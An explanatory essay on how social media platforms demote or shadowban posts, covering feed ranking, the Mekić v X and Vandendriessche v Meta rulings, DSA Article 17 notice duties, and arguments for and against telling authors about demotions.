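# Should people be told when automated systems demote their posts?

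## How platforms demote posts and why authors cannot see it

Social media platforms often respond to an unwelcome post by having software show it to fewer people instead of deleting it. This is called demotion, or downranking. The platform lowers a post's or an account's place in feeds, recommendations or search because a rule or a classifier marked it as undesirable. A classifier is software that sorts posts into categories such as spam or nudity, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Many platforms do not tell authors that their posts have been demoted, and whether they should is now a question for legislators and courts as well as the platforms.

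In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, posted a link on X (formerly Twitter) to a news article about an EU plan against child sexual abuse material. He objected that the plan would mean scanning the chats of hundreds of millions of people. The article contained the words "child porn", and X's automated detection system flagged the post as a possible breach of its policy against child abuse, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. X did not remove the post. But the Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that for some time afterwards X left Mekić's posts out of search results, kept them out of the timelines of people who did not already follow him, and did not suggest his name when other users began typing it to mention him.

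X did not notify Mekić of the restriction. He had over 20,000 followers, and other users told him they had trouble finding his account, according to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case*. (The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms.) He wrote to X and got a stock reply saying that a specialist would review the request and "may get back to you in select cases". X's representative told him which post had triggered the restriction only on 12 January 2024, after he had gone to court. The representative added that X had looked again, found no violation and lifted the restriction.

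### How a feed is built

Software builds a feed such as X's "For You" timeline separately for each viewer, in steps, and does not include everything people have posted. X released the code behind its feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), so at least the outline of the process is public.

The software begins by gathering candidate posts. X's documentation for the code (2026) describes two pools, one of posts from accounts the viewer follows and one of posts found across the rest of the platform. In *Do Not Recommend*, the communication scholar Gillespie (2022) describes the same step at YouTube. Ranking millions of videos for every request would take too long, so YouTube's software first picks a few hundred, mostly by recent popularity and similarity to what the viewer has watched.

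To rank the candidate posts, a model then estimates how likely the viewer is to do various things with each one, such as like it or reply to it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the platform has chosen and adds up the results. The sum is the ranking score, which determines how high the post appears for that viewer. Some weights count against a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out that, in an earlier formula Twitter published, the chance that a viewer would press something like "not interested in this tweet" counted heavily against it.

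Demotion happens when separate checks lower some scores further or exclude posts. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 30% chance of liking a post, 10% of reposting it, 5% of replying and 1% of pressing "not interested", and the weights for these actions are 1, 3, 6 and −10. The ranking score is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.80, which puts the post fifth out of 300 candidates. The viewer usually stops scrolling after about 40 posts, by which point scores have fallen to 0.45.

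Now a classifier marks the post as undesirable. The platform multiplies the scores of marked posts by 0.2, so this post's score falls from 0.80 to 0.16 and it drops to around 200th place. The post still appears on the author's profile, but this viewer will not see it in their feed.

A milder penalty would have had less effect. With a multiplier of 0.7, the post would have scored 0.56 and stayed within the first 40. The same penalty also affects viewers differently, because each has a different list of competing posts. Someone who follows a handful of accounts and scrolls to the bottom may well see a post that scores 0.16. Gillespie notes that a demoted video can even rank high for a viewer whose search and viewing history match it closely enough. The loss of viewers also compounds, because a post that loses its first few hundred viewers also loses their likes and reposts, and the viewers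 those would have brought.

Real systems are more complicated than this because they can combine hundreds of signals, and platforms often change the weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, expresses doubt that releasing part of X's code brings much clarity, partly because the role of X's AI model, Grok, in choosing posts remains unclear.

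The mark that triggers a penalty usually comes from a classifier that engineers have trained on examples judged by human raters. According to Gillespie, Facebook seems to use the same classifiers for removal and demotion. It removes posts that score high enough and reduces the reach of those that score just below that. YouTube built a separate classifier for demotion. It gave its raters more time per video than moderators normally get and encouraged them to look things up on Google. Classifiers only make estimates, and Mekić's link to a news story is the sort of post they get wrong.

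### Other restrictions, and the word "shadowban"

Demotion in the strict sense leaves a post in the ranking with a lower score. Delisting keeps a post or account out of search, suggestions or recommendations, though it stays online. The software drops a delisted post before ranking, so users cannot reach it by scrolling. Tumblr used to do this with pornography. Users could post it and tag it "#porn", but a search for that tag returned nothing. Mekić was also delisted from search, name suggestions and the feeds of people who did not follow him.

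*An end to shadow banning* (Leerssen, 2023) describes how Twitter also hid replies with "reply deboosts", which moved a user's replies to the bottom of a conversation and put them behind a prompt to show more. Age limits hide a post only from younger viewers. A platform can also limit a post by region or show it only to the author's followers. Lawyers call all of these "visibility restrictions".

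Platforms can restrict visibility openly. Reddit "quarantines" some of its forums, which keeps their posts off the front page and out of search results for non-subscribers, and visitors to these forums see a warning page first. People call secret restrictions "shadowbans", a term whose meaning has changed.

Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, traces shadowbanning to early online communities and bulletin boards, where a moderator could make an offending user invisible to everyone else. The site still looked normal to that user, who might notice only that nobody answered. Today people use "shadowban" for any visibility restriction the author does not know about. X shadowbanned Mekić only in this newer sense, since his followers could still read his posts.

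The newer meaning has spread widely. Donald Trump accused social media companies in 2018, without evidence, of shadowbanning conservatives, and sex workers, LGBT+ users and climate activists have complained of being shadowbanned too. In July 2026, users in Delhi began using the word during protests over an alleged exam paper leak because their posts seemed to be reaching fewer people. Aanchal C (2026) cautions in *What Is Shadowban* that ordinary changes to a ranking system can also cause such drops.

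Platforms have made use of the gap between the two meanings of "shadowban". When Twitter denied shadowbanning in 2018, it defined the practice as deliberately making content "undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it", without that person's knowledge. The denial may have been true, but as Leerssen observes, it left open whether Twitter was downranking people without notice, which was what most of the complaints were about. Kelley Cotter found much the same in Instagram's statements, which avoided outright falsehood but never defined the word consistently. Gillespie writes of "reduction" instead, because a critic who says "shadowban" makes the accusation easy for the platform to deny.

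### Why removal leaves traces and demotion leaves almost none

When a platform removes a video, anyone can see that it is gone, and the author normally gets an alert. A platform could not hide a removal for long, because views, likes and comments would all stop at once, and a suspicious author could log out and look for the video or ask a friend to.

A friend who looks for a demoted post can still find it. The post reaches fewer people than it would have otherwise, but nobody outside the platform knows how many that would have been. Gillespie says a post has no "normal" reach to measure against. Its reach depends on how good it is, who happened to see it early, what else people were posting, what was in the news, and where the platform had set its thresholds that day. Some doubt that demotion can be separated from ordinary ranking at all. A fall in views that looks to the author like a penalty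 may come from a bored audience, stronger competition, or a change that affected every account on the platform.

Suppose an author's last five posts drew 400, 2,600, 900, 5,100 and 650 views. These numbers are invented, but such variation is not unusual. The next post draws 500. If the platform demoted it, the post might have lost thousands of viewers, but 500 is still within the author's usual range.

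Authors mostly lack the data that would help them detect a demotion. Leerssen notes that most platforms offer little more than total counts of views and engagement. An author cannot see how high a post ranked in any given feed, or where it ranked before a penalty. An author who could see the multiplier of 0.2 in the example above would know at once that the post had been demoted, but that number stays inside the platform's own system. A platform could make detection harder still by lowering a post gradually, which would avoid a sudden drop.

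Outsiders can detect some restrictions. Delisting is the easiest to detect, because anyone can search for the account and see whether it comes up. Researchers built public tools, including Shadowban.eu, that ran such searches on Twitter automatically. Demotion is much harder to detect. Researchers have to collect rankings on a large scale, using bots or volunteers who share what they see, and even then they find mainly the drastic cases. People were able to alert Mekić because his account did not come up when they searched for his name. If X had only multiplied his scores by 0.2, the account would have come up as usual.

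X has become slightly more open about demotion. In August 2026 it published code that affects how visible a post is in the For You feed and began testing a tool that shows people any labels on their account or posts that might limit their reach (Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026). By late September the tool was still open only to certain accounts and delivered its results in a data format that most people would struggle to read (Begeek, *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X*, 2026).

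### Borderline posts

Platforms have long used ranking to demote spam, duplicates and clickbait. In the late 2010s they began using it to demote posts that came close to breaking their rules without doing so. Facebook had mentioned showing fewer hoaxes as early as 2015. In May 2018, after two years of criticism for amplifying misinformation, it announced that it would reduce the spread of posts that were misleading or harmful but broke none of its policies. YouTube followed in January 2019 with a policy on what it called "borderline content", such as videos that promoted fake miracle cures, said the earth was flat or made blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

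In July 2021 Facebook said that since the start of the pandemic it had removed over 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation, and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million others, or about nine for every one removed. It is harder to tell how well such policies work. In late 2019 YouTube claimed that Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to, but nobody else could check the figure because YouTube itself decided which videos counted as borderline.

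A platform writes its own rules, so it could ban the posts it now demotes. In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company demotes them instead. He argued that wherever Facebook drew the line, posts would attract more engagement the closer they came to it, even from people who said afterwards that they disliked them. A stricter rule would only move this rise in engagement to the new line, whereas a penalty that grew as posts neared the line would remove the reward for approaching it. He illustrated this with two curves that, according to Gillespie, look mathematical but are not. Gillespie doubts the theory, and thinks it lets Facebook attribute to human nature a demand that its own ranking may have helped to create. Facebook later offered a justification that seems stronger, which is that people choose whom to follow but not what a platform recommends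 to them, so the platform should hold its recommendations to a higher standard.

In informal conversations with a dozen or more employees of five large platforms, Gillespie also heard less high-minded reasons. Demotion carries less political risk than removal because it is harder to call censorship. It also lets a company act quickly against something new before writing a rule that defines it. And a post that stays up can keep earning advertising money from people who seek it out, although Gillespie seems to be inferring this motive. He kept the conversations confidential, so readers have to take them on trust, but nothing in them is surprising. Leerssen points out that because platforms presented demotion as the milder remedy for doubtful cases, those cases get the treatment that authors are least able to notice or contest.

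Platforms may have several reasons for not telling authors about a demotion. X argued before the Amsterdam court that the sheer number of posts made individual messages impossible, though it brought no evidence for this. Demotion is also newer than removal and harder to explain usefully to an author, so platforms may not yet be in the habit of giving notice. A spammer who learns of a penalty can open a new account or keep adjusting posts until the classifier lets them through. Leerssen suggests that silence spares platforms bad press, a reason they are unlikely to offer themselves.

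## What the law requires platforms to tell authors

In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules to tell the author and give reasons. The requirement has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to smaller ones since February 2024. It covers every "hosting service", meaning any service that stores what its users upload, so a small web forum must explain demotions to its members, as Facebook must.

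### Which decisions count

Article 17 applies only when a platform imposes a restriction because it considers content illegal or incompatible with its own terms. The full text, reproduced in Prighter's *Statement of reasons*, lists restrictions on the visibility of specific posts, on payments, on access to the service and on the account itself. The visibility restrictions include removal, disabling access and "demoting content".

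The European Commission's original proposal covered only decisions to remove posts or disable access to them, as Husovec (2024) points out in *Fair Moderation Process*. The European Parliament and the Council widened it to include demotion. Recital 55 makes clear that restrictions of visibility include demotion in rankings or recommender systems, as well as blocking users from an online community without their knowledge, which it calls "shadow banning". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They guide courts but create no duties of their own.

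It is harder to say when a platform has acted because a post is "incompatible" with its terms. Husovec notes that Article 17 does not require a platform to notify an author whose post sinks because advertisers have paid for the places above it. The law is less clear on borderline posts, which platforms demote although they break no rule on what may stay up. A platform could argue that it never found these posts incompatible with its terms. But the DSA defines terms and conditions as all the clauses that govern the relationship between platform and user, whatever the platform calls them, and a published policy of reducing the reach of certain posts looks like such a clause. If it were not, a platform could escape Article 17 by moving a type of post from its banned list to its demoted list.

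The phrase "specific items of information" is also hard to interpret. Husovec thinks a platform must give each affected author an explanation if it loads a blacklist into its recommender system, but need only make a general public disclosure if it redesigns the system to show less violent content overall. He concedes that the DSA has no elegant answer here.

A demotion triggered by a classifier falls between these cases. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a classifier marked one post and the platform cut that post's score to a fifth. The platform's rule covered a whole category, but the post lost reach because the software marked that post in particular, which looks like a restriction on a specific item. Article 17 also requires platforms to disclose their use of automated means, which would make little sense if automated decisions fell outside the article. As far as the commentary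 shows, no EU court has settled the point, and Husovec expects major difficulties. He worries that a very broad reading would strain the way platforms develop their products, while a very narrow one would defeat the purpose of the law.

Husovec also suggests that people other than authors may have a right to an explanation. Article 17 protects "any affected recipients of the service", and the DSA's definition of a recipient includes people who only use a service to read or watch. A registered viewer who can no longer see a removed video might therefore be entitled to an explanation, for instance on a page left in the video's place. Husovec calls this reading possible but somewhat unintended. It would be harder to apply to demotion, since a viewer cannot easily be "affected" by the demotion of a post that was never certain to appear in their feed.

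### What the statement must contain, and when

The notice that Article 17 requires, called a statement of reasons, must identify the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries where it applies. It must give the facts behind the decision, including whether the platform acted on a report or on its own initiative, and disclose any use of automated means. It must also cite the law or rule in question, explain why the post breaches it, and set out how the author can challenge the decision.

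A proper statement to Mekić could have been quite short. X would have had to tell him that it was keeping his account out of search and recommendations, that software had flagged his post of 11 October 2023, which policy the post seemed to breach and why, and how he could complain.

A platform must give the author the statement no later than the date the restriction begins, "regardless of why or how it was imposed", and without waiting for a request. It may automate the statements, and Husovec expects the biggest platforms to do so. Compliance varies a good deal between platforms.

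Article 17 requires the statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and precise enough for the author to use the available remedies. The list of required contents does not include a classifier's threshold, the signals it relies on or the size of the penalty. An author can learn that software flagged a post for suspected child abuse material without learning how the software works.

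### When a platform may stay silent

The main exception is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. Content must meet all three conditions to qualify. A network of fake accounts that sells counterfeit watches would qualify. Husovec observes that a network that floods a platform with war propaganda usually would not, because its posts are deceptive and numerous but not commercial. On the face of it, then, a platform that catches a state-run influence campaign must send the operators a statement of reasons for each post it restricts. An honest business that posts too many advertisements is also outside the exception, because its posts are not deceptive.

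Platforms also do not have to notify an author if they have no electronic contact details for that person. Article 17 does not cover restrictions ordered by a national authority under Article 9 of the DSA, which has its own rules on informing the author.

The DSA has no exception for people who repeatedly break the rules, but an older EU law does. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects businesses that sell through online marketplaces, app stores and similar services. A platform that restricts or suspends a trader's goods or services must give reasons before or when the measure takes effect. It need not do so if it can show that the trader repeatedly broke its terms and that this led the platform to end the trader's use of the service altogether.

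That exception is narrower than it sounds, because a trader removed entirely from a marketplace will notice even if the platform withholds its reasons. Extending the exception to demotion would go much further, because repeat offenders might never learn that they had been demoted. The regulation may also be repealed. The Commission proposed this in November 2025, with transitional arrangements for some provisions, on the view that later laws such as the DSA had largely superseded it.

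News media have a stronger right than ordinary authors because they can respond to a demotion before it happens. Under the European Media Freedom Act, which took effect in August 2025, a very large platform that wants to restrict the visibility of a media outlet's content under its terms must first send the outlet a statement of reasons. It must then give the outlet 24 hours to reply, according to Virkkunen (2026), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*. The right applies only to outlets within the scope of the act's Article 18, and it does not override a platform's duty under the DSA to reduce serious risks. Advance notice would suit most posts poorly, since a post may well reach most of its audience within 24 hours.

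### Why the right to appeal depends on notice

Article 20 of the DSA requires all but the smallest platforms to let authors who receive a statement of reasons complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, so a platform may not leave them entirely to software. Under Article 21, the author can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Its decisions do not bind the platform, but the author pays little or nothing, and the platform normally pays the fees. The author can also go to court.

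The right to complain does not help an author who never hears of the decision. The six-month period for complaints under Article 20 begins on the day the platform informs the author, so an author who is never told never runs out of time, but also has no reason to complain. An author who suspects something has to guess what the platform did, when, and under which rule, and the platform can reply that there is nothing to appeal.

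Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, credits the DSA's safeguards with restoring millions of posts that platforms had removed. Authors have no comparable way to get a wrongly demoted post restored unless the platform tells them about the demotion.

### Mekić against X

Mekić could go to court because other users noticed the problem for him. *Shadowbanned on X* (van de Kerkhof and Goanta, 2024) reports that on 13 October 2023, two days after the post that X's software had flagged, he posted his own newspaper article accusing the Commission of disinformation campaigns and illegal advertising. It did not come up in searches, so he emailed X that day to ask about a search ban and got the stock reply on 15 October.

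On 24 October he brought a claim in Amsterdam under the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles disputes worth up to €5,000, and represented himself. On 14 November X wrote again, explaining in general terms that it had automated mechanisms for finding posts associated with child sexual exploitation and that these could lead to temporary restrictions on an account. According to DSA Observatory, X neither confirmed nor denied in that message that it had restricted his account. X first named the post in its third message, in January.

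In its ruling of 5 July 2024, the court first considered Mekić's contract, since he paid for X's premium service. X argued that he could still use the most important features and that its terms allowed it to limit posts' visibility as it saw fit. The court held that a clause letting X suspend a paid service for any reason, without notice, was unfair under EU consumer law and so did not bind him. It also noted that his followers were a tiny fraction of X's roughly 64 million users, so it was important that non-followers could find him. X could not excuse the breach by citing its fight against child abuse material, because the post contained none.

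X's best argument on Article 17 was that the article refers to "specific items of information", while X had restricted a whole account. The court found that the article still covered a shadowban. That must be right, because otherwise a platform could avoid giving notice by hiding all of an author's posts instead of one.

X then claimed that its three messages had met the duty, but the court found that they lacked proper information on the nature of the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule X relied on and the means of redress. The court also rejected X's complaint that the volume of posts made this a disproportionate burden, saying that compliance matters most on the largest platforms, on which the DSA deliberately places heavier duties. DSA Observatory accepts that the burden could be heavy and that notice might help spammers and cybercriminals. But Article 17 contains no general proportionality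 test, so the judge had no basis for an exemption. If the burden ever became excessive, courts could exempt the most trivial measures or read the spam exception more generously. DSA Observatory says platforms' failure to comply is a much bigger problem at present.

The court ordered X to pay Mekić $1.87, a share of his subscription fee for the period of the restriction. It also found that a stock email did not meet the DSA's Article 12 requirement to provide a point of contact, and ordered X to give him a real one or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

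Accounts of the ruling differ on whether Mekić also won a formal declaration that X had breached Article 17. DSA Observatory lists the declaration among the claims the court granted. Van de Kerkhof and Goanta report that the court refused it because X had explained itself during the proceedings and Mekić no longer had a legal interest in the declaration. Their account is more convincing because they cite the ruling paragraph by paragraph. If they are right, a platform can fail to give notice, supply the reasons once the author has sued, and avoid a formal declaration of breach.

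The damages compensated Mekić for a service he had paid for and did not fully receive. The court did not decide whether an author who pays nothing could claim damages, or whether failing to tell an author about a correct demotion is a wrong in itself.

Proof was a problem even for Mekić. In a parallel case, he used data protection law to request the "blacklists" he thought X had put him on, and X denied that any existed. The court thought it reasonable to assume that such lists existed, but found that he had not produced enough evidence of them. His litigation against X has since led to an April 2026 appeal ruling that dealt with X's claims to secrecy.

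Higher courts may yet limit other authors' ability to rely on the DSA in court. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that it is unclear from EU case law whether individuals can sue platforms for breaching the DSA or must leave enforcement to the authorities. The Amsterdam court let Mekić rely on the DSA, but its ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

### Vandendriessche against Meta

A month before the Amsterdam ruling, a Belgian court awarded a much larger sum for a hidden demotion without using the DSA. In early 2021 Facebook's owner, Meta, restricted the Facebook pages of Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, citing hate speech, support for dangerous individuals and bullying. One measure reduced his page's organic reach, which is the number of people who saw his posts without paid advertising.

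The events happened before the DSA applied, so the Ghent Court of Appeal relied mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Stolle (2024) explains in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* that the court found the demotion had such effects, because a politician needs to reach people, but that deleting individual posts and putting warnings on the page did not. Meta could show human involvement in only one of its sanctions. It had given Vandendriessche no way to contest the demotion, and its privacy policy did not properly explain that software was making such decisions.

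The court also found that Meta had failed to perform its contract in good faith. Meta told users when they had broken a rule, but not what the consequences of each violation would be. The demotion also did not affect paid advertising, which in the court's view gave the impression that Meta imposed only sanctions that did it no financial harm.

Vandendriessche received €27,279.03, according to DSA Observatory. He had bought advertisements to reach his own followers, and the court accepted that the demotion had made this necessary. It also thought that Meta's warnings on his page had probably damaged his reputation.

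He was less successful in claiming that the demotion had continued after 2021. In October 2022 the same court had made an interim order for Meta to lift it, with a penalty of €1,000 an hour. By June 2024 the judges were no longer convinced that it was still in place. Vandendriessche's figures showed that his reach was still well below its 2020 level. But the court was persuaded by Meta's reply that reach depends on many things, including what someone posts and how often, and that it had cut the distribution of social content across the whole platform in 2021. Even with lawyers and years of figures, he could not show whether he was still being demoted.

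The GDPR is less likely to help most people than Article 17, because an author must show that the demotion affected them significantly. That is easier for a politician than for someone who posts about their garden, and the Ghent court stressed that its judgment did not automatically apply to other users. Article 17 has no such requirement, so Vandendriessche would not have needed to prove significant effects to be entitled to an explanation under it.

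### The Commission's case against Meta

The Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, and national authorities enforce it against the rest. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

On 30 April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta. SCL's *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram* (2024) reported that the suspected infringements included Meta's policies and practices on political content. According to DSA Observatory, the investigation also covered Meta's compliance with Article 17(1) and the information and redress it gave users over the demotion of political content. The proceedings gave the Commission a chance to test the duty to notify across all of Facebook and Instagram, without relying on individual authors to discover that their posts had been demoted.

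More than two and a half years later, the Commission has not decided that issue. It concentrated first on how people report illegal content and appeal against moderation. In October 2025 it found provisionally that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of Meta's promises legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Within four months Meta must add a text box to its appeal form and let users attach up to three files. These changes help authors who know that they have something to appeal against.

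On the same day, the Commission closed two other parts of the proceedings because the conditions for continuing them were not met. It is unclear whether the Article 17 question was among them. The visibility of political content remains under investigation, but Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the Commission has no open proceedings on Meta's content moderation and complaint routes. This suggests that the general question of notice has lapsed, though the one about political content has not. The Commission told her that ending the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings.

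The European Commission has moved faster on other parts of the case. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had been seen billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission may reasonably regard fraud as more urgent than unexplained demotion. Still, a self-represented litigant in Amsterdam has so far done more for authors who want notice than the Commission, which has the power to impose fines.

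### Britain and the United States

British authors have weaker rights. The UK's Online Safety Act lets users complain if moderation technology has made their posts less likely to be seen and the platform used it in a way that breached its own terms. In *Shadow bans*, Horten (2024) thinks this could cover shadowbans but points out that the act lacks the DSA's procedural safeguards. British authors therefore have to find out about a hidden demotion before they can complain about it.

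Two American states passed laws in 2021 that went further than the DSA in some respects. Florida barred large platforms from shadowbanning users without notifying them, and defined shadowbanning to include any step, by a person or an algorithm, that limits how many other users see a post. Platforms had seven days to send a written notice with a "thorough rationale" and an explanation of any algorithm that had flagged the post. Authors could claim up to $100,000 in damages. The DSA requires platforms to disclose that they used software, whereas Florida required them to explain how the software had found the post, which is especially useful information for spammers.

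Texas required platforms to notify authors and hear appeals only when they removed posts. Its law treated "de-boosting" as a form of censorship and prohibited it when it was based on the author's viewpoint. But authors had no right to be told of a demotion, so they would have had trouble discovering violations.

NetChoice and another technology trade association challenged both laws under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that Florida's requirement that platforms explain each decision was probably unconstitutional. Platforms make millions of such decisions, and the court reasoned that the threat of huge damages could discourage them from moderating at all. Another appeals court upheld the Texas law that year, including its notice requirement.

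The US Supreme Court set aside both judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024 because neither court had properly considered the full range of services and activities that the laws covered. It did not decide whether a state may require individual explanations. It left the lower courts to decide whether the required disclosures would unduly burden the platforms' own expression. The amount of detail and the size of the penalty matter a good deal under that test, so a short notice with modest penalties would be easier to defend than Florida's version.

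## Three positions on who should be told

Florida and the EU both started from the view that platforms should tell authors about demotions. People who study or practice moderation are divided on this. Human rights groups and several scholars want platforms to tell every affected author, with few exceptions. Platform staff and some of the platforms' critics think certain demotions work only if the author does not know. Others want platforms to disclose some information, to the author or to the public, and withhold whatever would do harm.

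### Telling every affected author

The main argument for universal notice is that a right to appeal is useless without it. Leerssen distinguishes secret penalties from unexplained ones. If a platform deletes a video without giving a reason, the author can still write to the platform, complain in public, ask whether other people have had the same problem, or leave. Authors who don't know they have been penalised can't do any of these things or organise a protest together.

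YouTube pays creators part of the advertising money their videos earn, but it can exclude individual videos. Before 2018, creators usually could not tell which of their videos, if any, it had excluded, because payment statements did not break earnings down by video. That year YouTube began to show the status of each one. Now that they could see the exclusions, creators accused YouTube of inconsistency and discrimination, and some moved to other platforms or asked their viewers for donations. A platform might well see this reaction as a reason not to tell people when it penalizes their posts.

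The Santa Clara Principles set out what universal notice would involve. Human rights organisations, advocates and academics launched them in 2018, and a coalition including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19 prepared a second version in 2020 and 2021. The second version covers any action a company takes against a post or account for breaking its rules, including "algorithmic downranking". Under this version, the company should tell the user which post broke the rules, which specific clause it breached, how the company found it and how to appeal. If a government asked for the restriction, the company should name that government unless the law forbids it.

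Even the most detailed case for universal notice lets companies make exceptions, for instance for spam, phishing or malware, provided they publish what the exceptions are. This is looser than the DSA's exception for deceptive commercial spam, because each company can choose its own exceptions.

Twelve large companies, including Apple, Google, Facebook and Twitter, endorsed the Santa Clara Principles before the second version extended them to demotion. Their endorsement is therefore weak evidence that they accept a duty to tell people when their posts are demoted. The principles are also voluntary. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group and one of the principles' 14 authors, warns legislators in *User Notifications* (2021) against copying them wholesale into law.

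Zuckerberg hoped that demotion would let Facebook deal with misinformation without becoming "arbiters of truth". Because platforms do not tell authors about demotion, doubtful posts end up with the least visible penalty. Leerssen calls this "reverse proportionality" and writes, "Instead of a Ministry of Truth, we get a secret police." If one person posts a video that plainly breaks a rule on graphic violence, the platform deletes it, tells its author and considers an appeal. If another person posts a doubtful but permitted claim about a vaccine, the platform demotes the post without telling its author, so only the person who broke a rule gets a chance to put their case.

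Someone who supports demotion can still object to keeping it secret. A paper discussed on the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics argues that platforms should often demote harmful posts instead of removing them. It draws on international human rights law and also sets out what transparency platforms owe their users.

Some campaigners go further and deny that reach is separate from speech. OBSERVACOM's *Shadow banning* (2025), from a Latin American group that follows media regulation, cites a principle of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that expression and its dissemination are indivisible. On that view, hiding a post restricts its author's speech even if the post stays online. The court's rulings bind states, and a private company does not owe anyone an audience, but a notice rule would only require a platform to tell authors when it has decided to show their posts to fewer people.

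### A right to explanation, and a duty to the public

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a more general reason for notice. She argues that people subject to power have a right to explanation, based on their interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to understand the rules and how decision-makers apply them, so they can avoid penalties and get mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh did not write about social media, but Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, applies her argument to it in *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), an essay on the Blog of the APA.

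Brown prefers the term "hidden moderation" to "shadowbanning" but means much the same by it. Mekić's case shows how hidden moderation damages both interests that Vredenburgh describes. He could not avoid the penalty by linking to a different article, because he did not know that X objected to this one. He also could not point out that X's software had misclassified a news story as child abuse material.

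Vredenburgh, however, limits the right to "non-voluntary" institutions, meaning roughly those that exercise coercive power or distribute goods that matter for justice, and that people cannot reasonably do without. A platform can answer that anyone who dislikes its methods is free to close their account. Brown replies that platforms distribute attention, which people need to influence politics, and that it is hard to imagine a candidate winning office without the large ones. That is convincing for candidates and others whose work depends on an audience. It is much less convincing for somebody who shares holiday photographs with forty friends, whom a universal duty of notice would also cover. Some philosophers doubt that there is a right to explanation at all, because they think it superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to achieve its purpose.

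Brown is not persuaded that these objections succeed, but grants them for the sake of discussion and offers a second argument that does not depend on the right. Citizens of a democracy have a duty to help make its institutions just. A company wrongs them if it willingly creates, and profits from, a situation in which they cannot do this. Hidden moderation creates such a situation because the public cannot tell whether platforms give political speakers a fair chance to be heard. Groups across the political spectrum suspect that platforms suppress their posts, and nobody outside the platforms can check which of them are right.

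A sceptic could object that this argument would also condemn newspapers, which do not publish their reasons for rejecting letters, though few people think this wrongs the public. But a rejected letter-writer can see that the letter is not in the paper, and anyone can buy the paper and judge whether its letters page is fair. Nobody can check a whole platform this way, because every viewer gets a different feed. Tech Policy Press' *The Need to Make Content Moderation Transparent* makes the related point that people cannot choose sensibly between platforms without knowing how each one moderates.

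The weak point of the democratic argument is that it may not justify notifying each author. The argument is that the public should know whether moderation is fair overall, and Brown doubts that individual messages are the best way to achieve this.

### Keeping some demotions secret

Early forum moderators turned to secret bans because open ones often failed, as some of the people they banned came back under new names. A troublemaker who didn't know that nobody could see their posts had no obvious reason to open a new account. Hojati and Nault's *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning* quotes Michael Pryor, a co-founder of the software company Fog Creek, on using this method in one of the company's products. Such users, Pryor said, "get silenced and eventually just go away".

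The reasoning resembles that of computer security, where defenders assume that attackers will study whatever they reveal. Suppose a seller of counterfeit pills posts 20 versions of an advertisement, and the platform's classifier marks 13 of them. On this view, sending 13 notices would let the seller test the classifier, because the seller would know at once which seven versions got through and could base the next 20 on those. Without notices, the seller would have only the view counts to go on, and those rise and fall for many other reasons.

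Gabriel Nicholas, who studied shadowbanning at CDT, makes the best-known defence of secrecy outside the platforms, though he does not much like secrecy himself. In *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* (2022), he calls shadowbanning in some cases a "necessary evil". His examples are a provocateur who tries every misspelling of a racial slur to find one that the filter misses, and a Russian disinformation network that shares its own posts to boost them while avoiding spam filters. Telling such people what the platform has caught would give them a "playbook". In a CDT survey that Nicholas cites, 81% of social media users thought shadowbanning could sometimes be justified.

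Platform staff have made the same argument. After Facebook published a list of the kinds of post it demotes, its head of integrity policy, Jason Hirsch, said that it would not reveal how it demotes different types, such as spam and health misinformation. Press Gazette's *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion* reports him saying that Facebook had to keep this private "for adversarial reasons". A platform could keep its method secret and still tell an author that it had demoted a post, so his remark supports withholding explanations better than it supports withholding notice.

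Some warnings could also put other people in danger. Brown, who is generally against hidden moderation, gives the example of a 40-year-old who has repeatedly tried to befriend 14-year-olds. If the platform tells him that it has penalised his account, he learns that someone has noticed. He may become more careful, or approach the same children from another account. An appeal process seems unlikely to offer him anything that would justify that risk.

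Notice can also reach the wrong person. CDT gives the example of a hacked account, where a message to the user would go to the hacker. The example comes from a discussion of legal demands to take posts down, but it applies to moderation too. An account that suddenly starts sending out cryptocurrency scams may well have been hacked, and its real owner needs to be told some other way.

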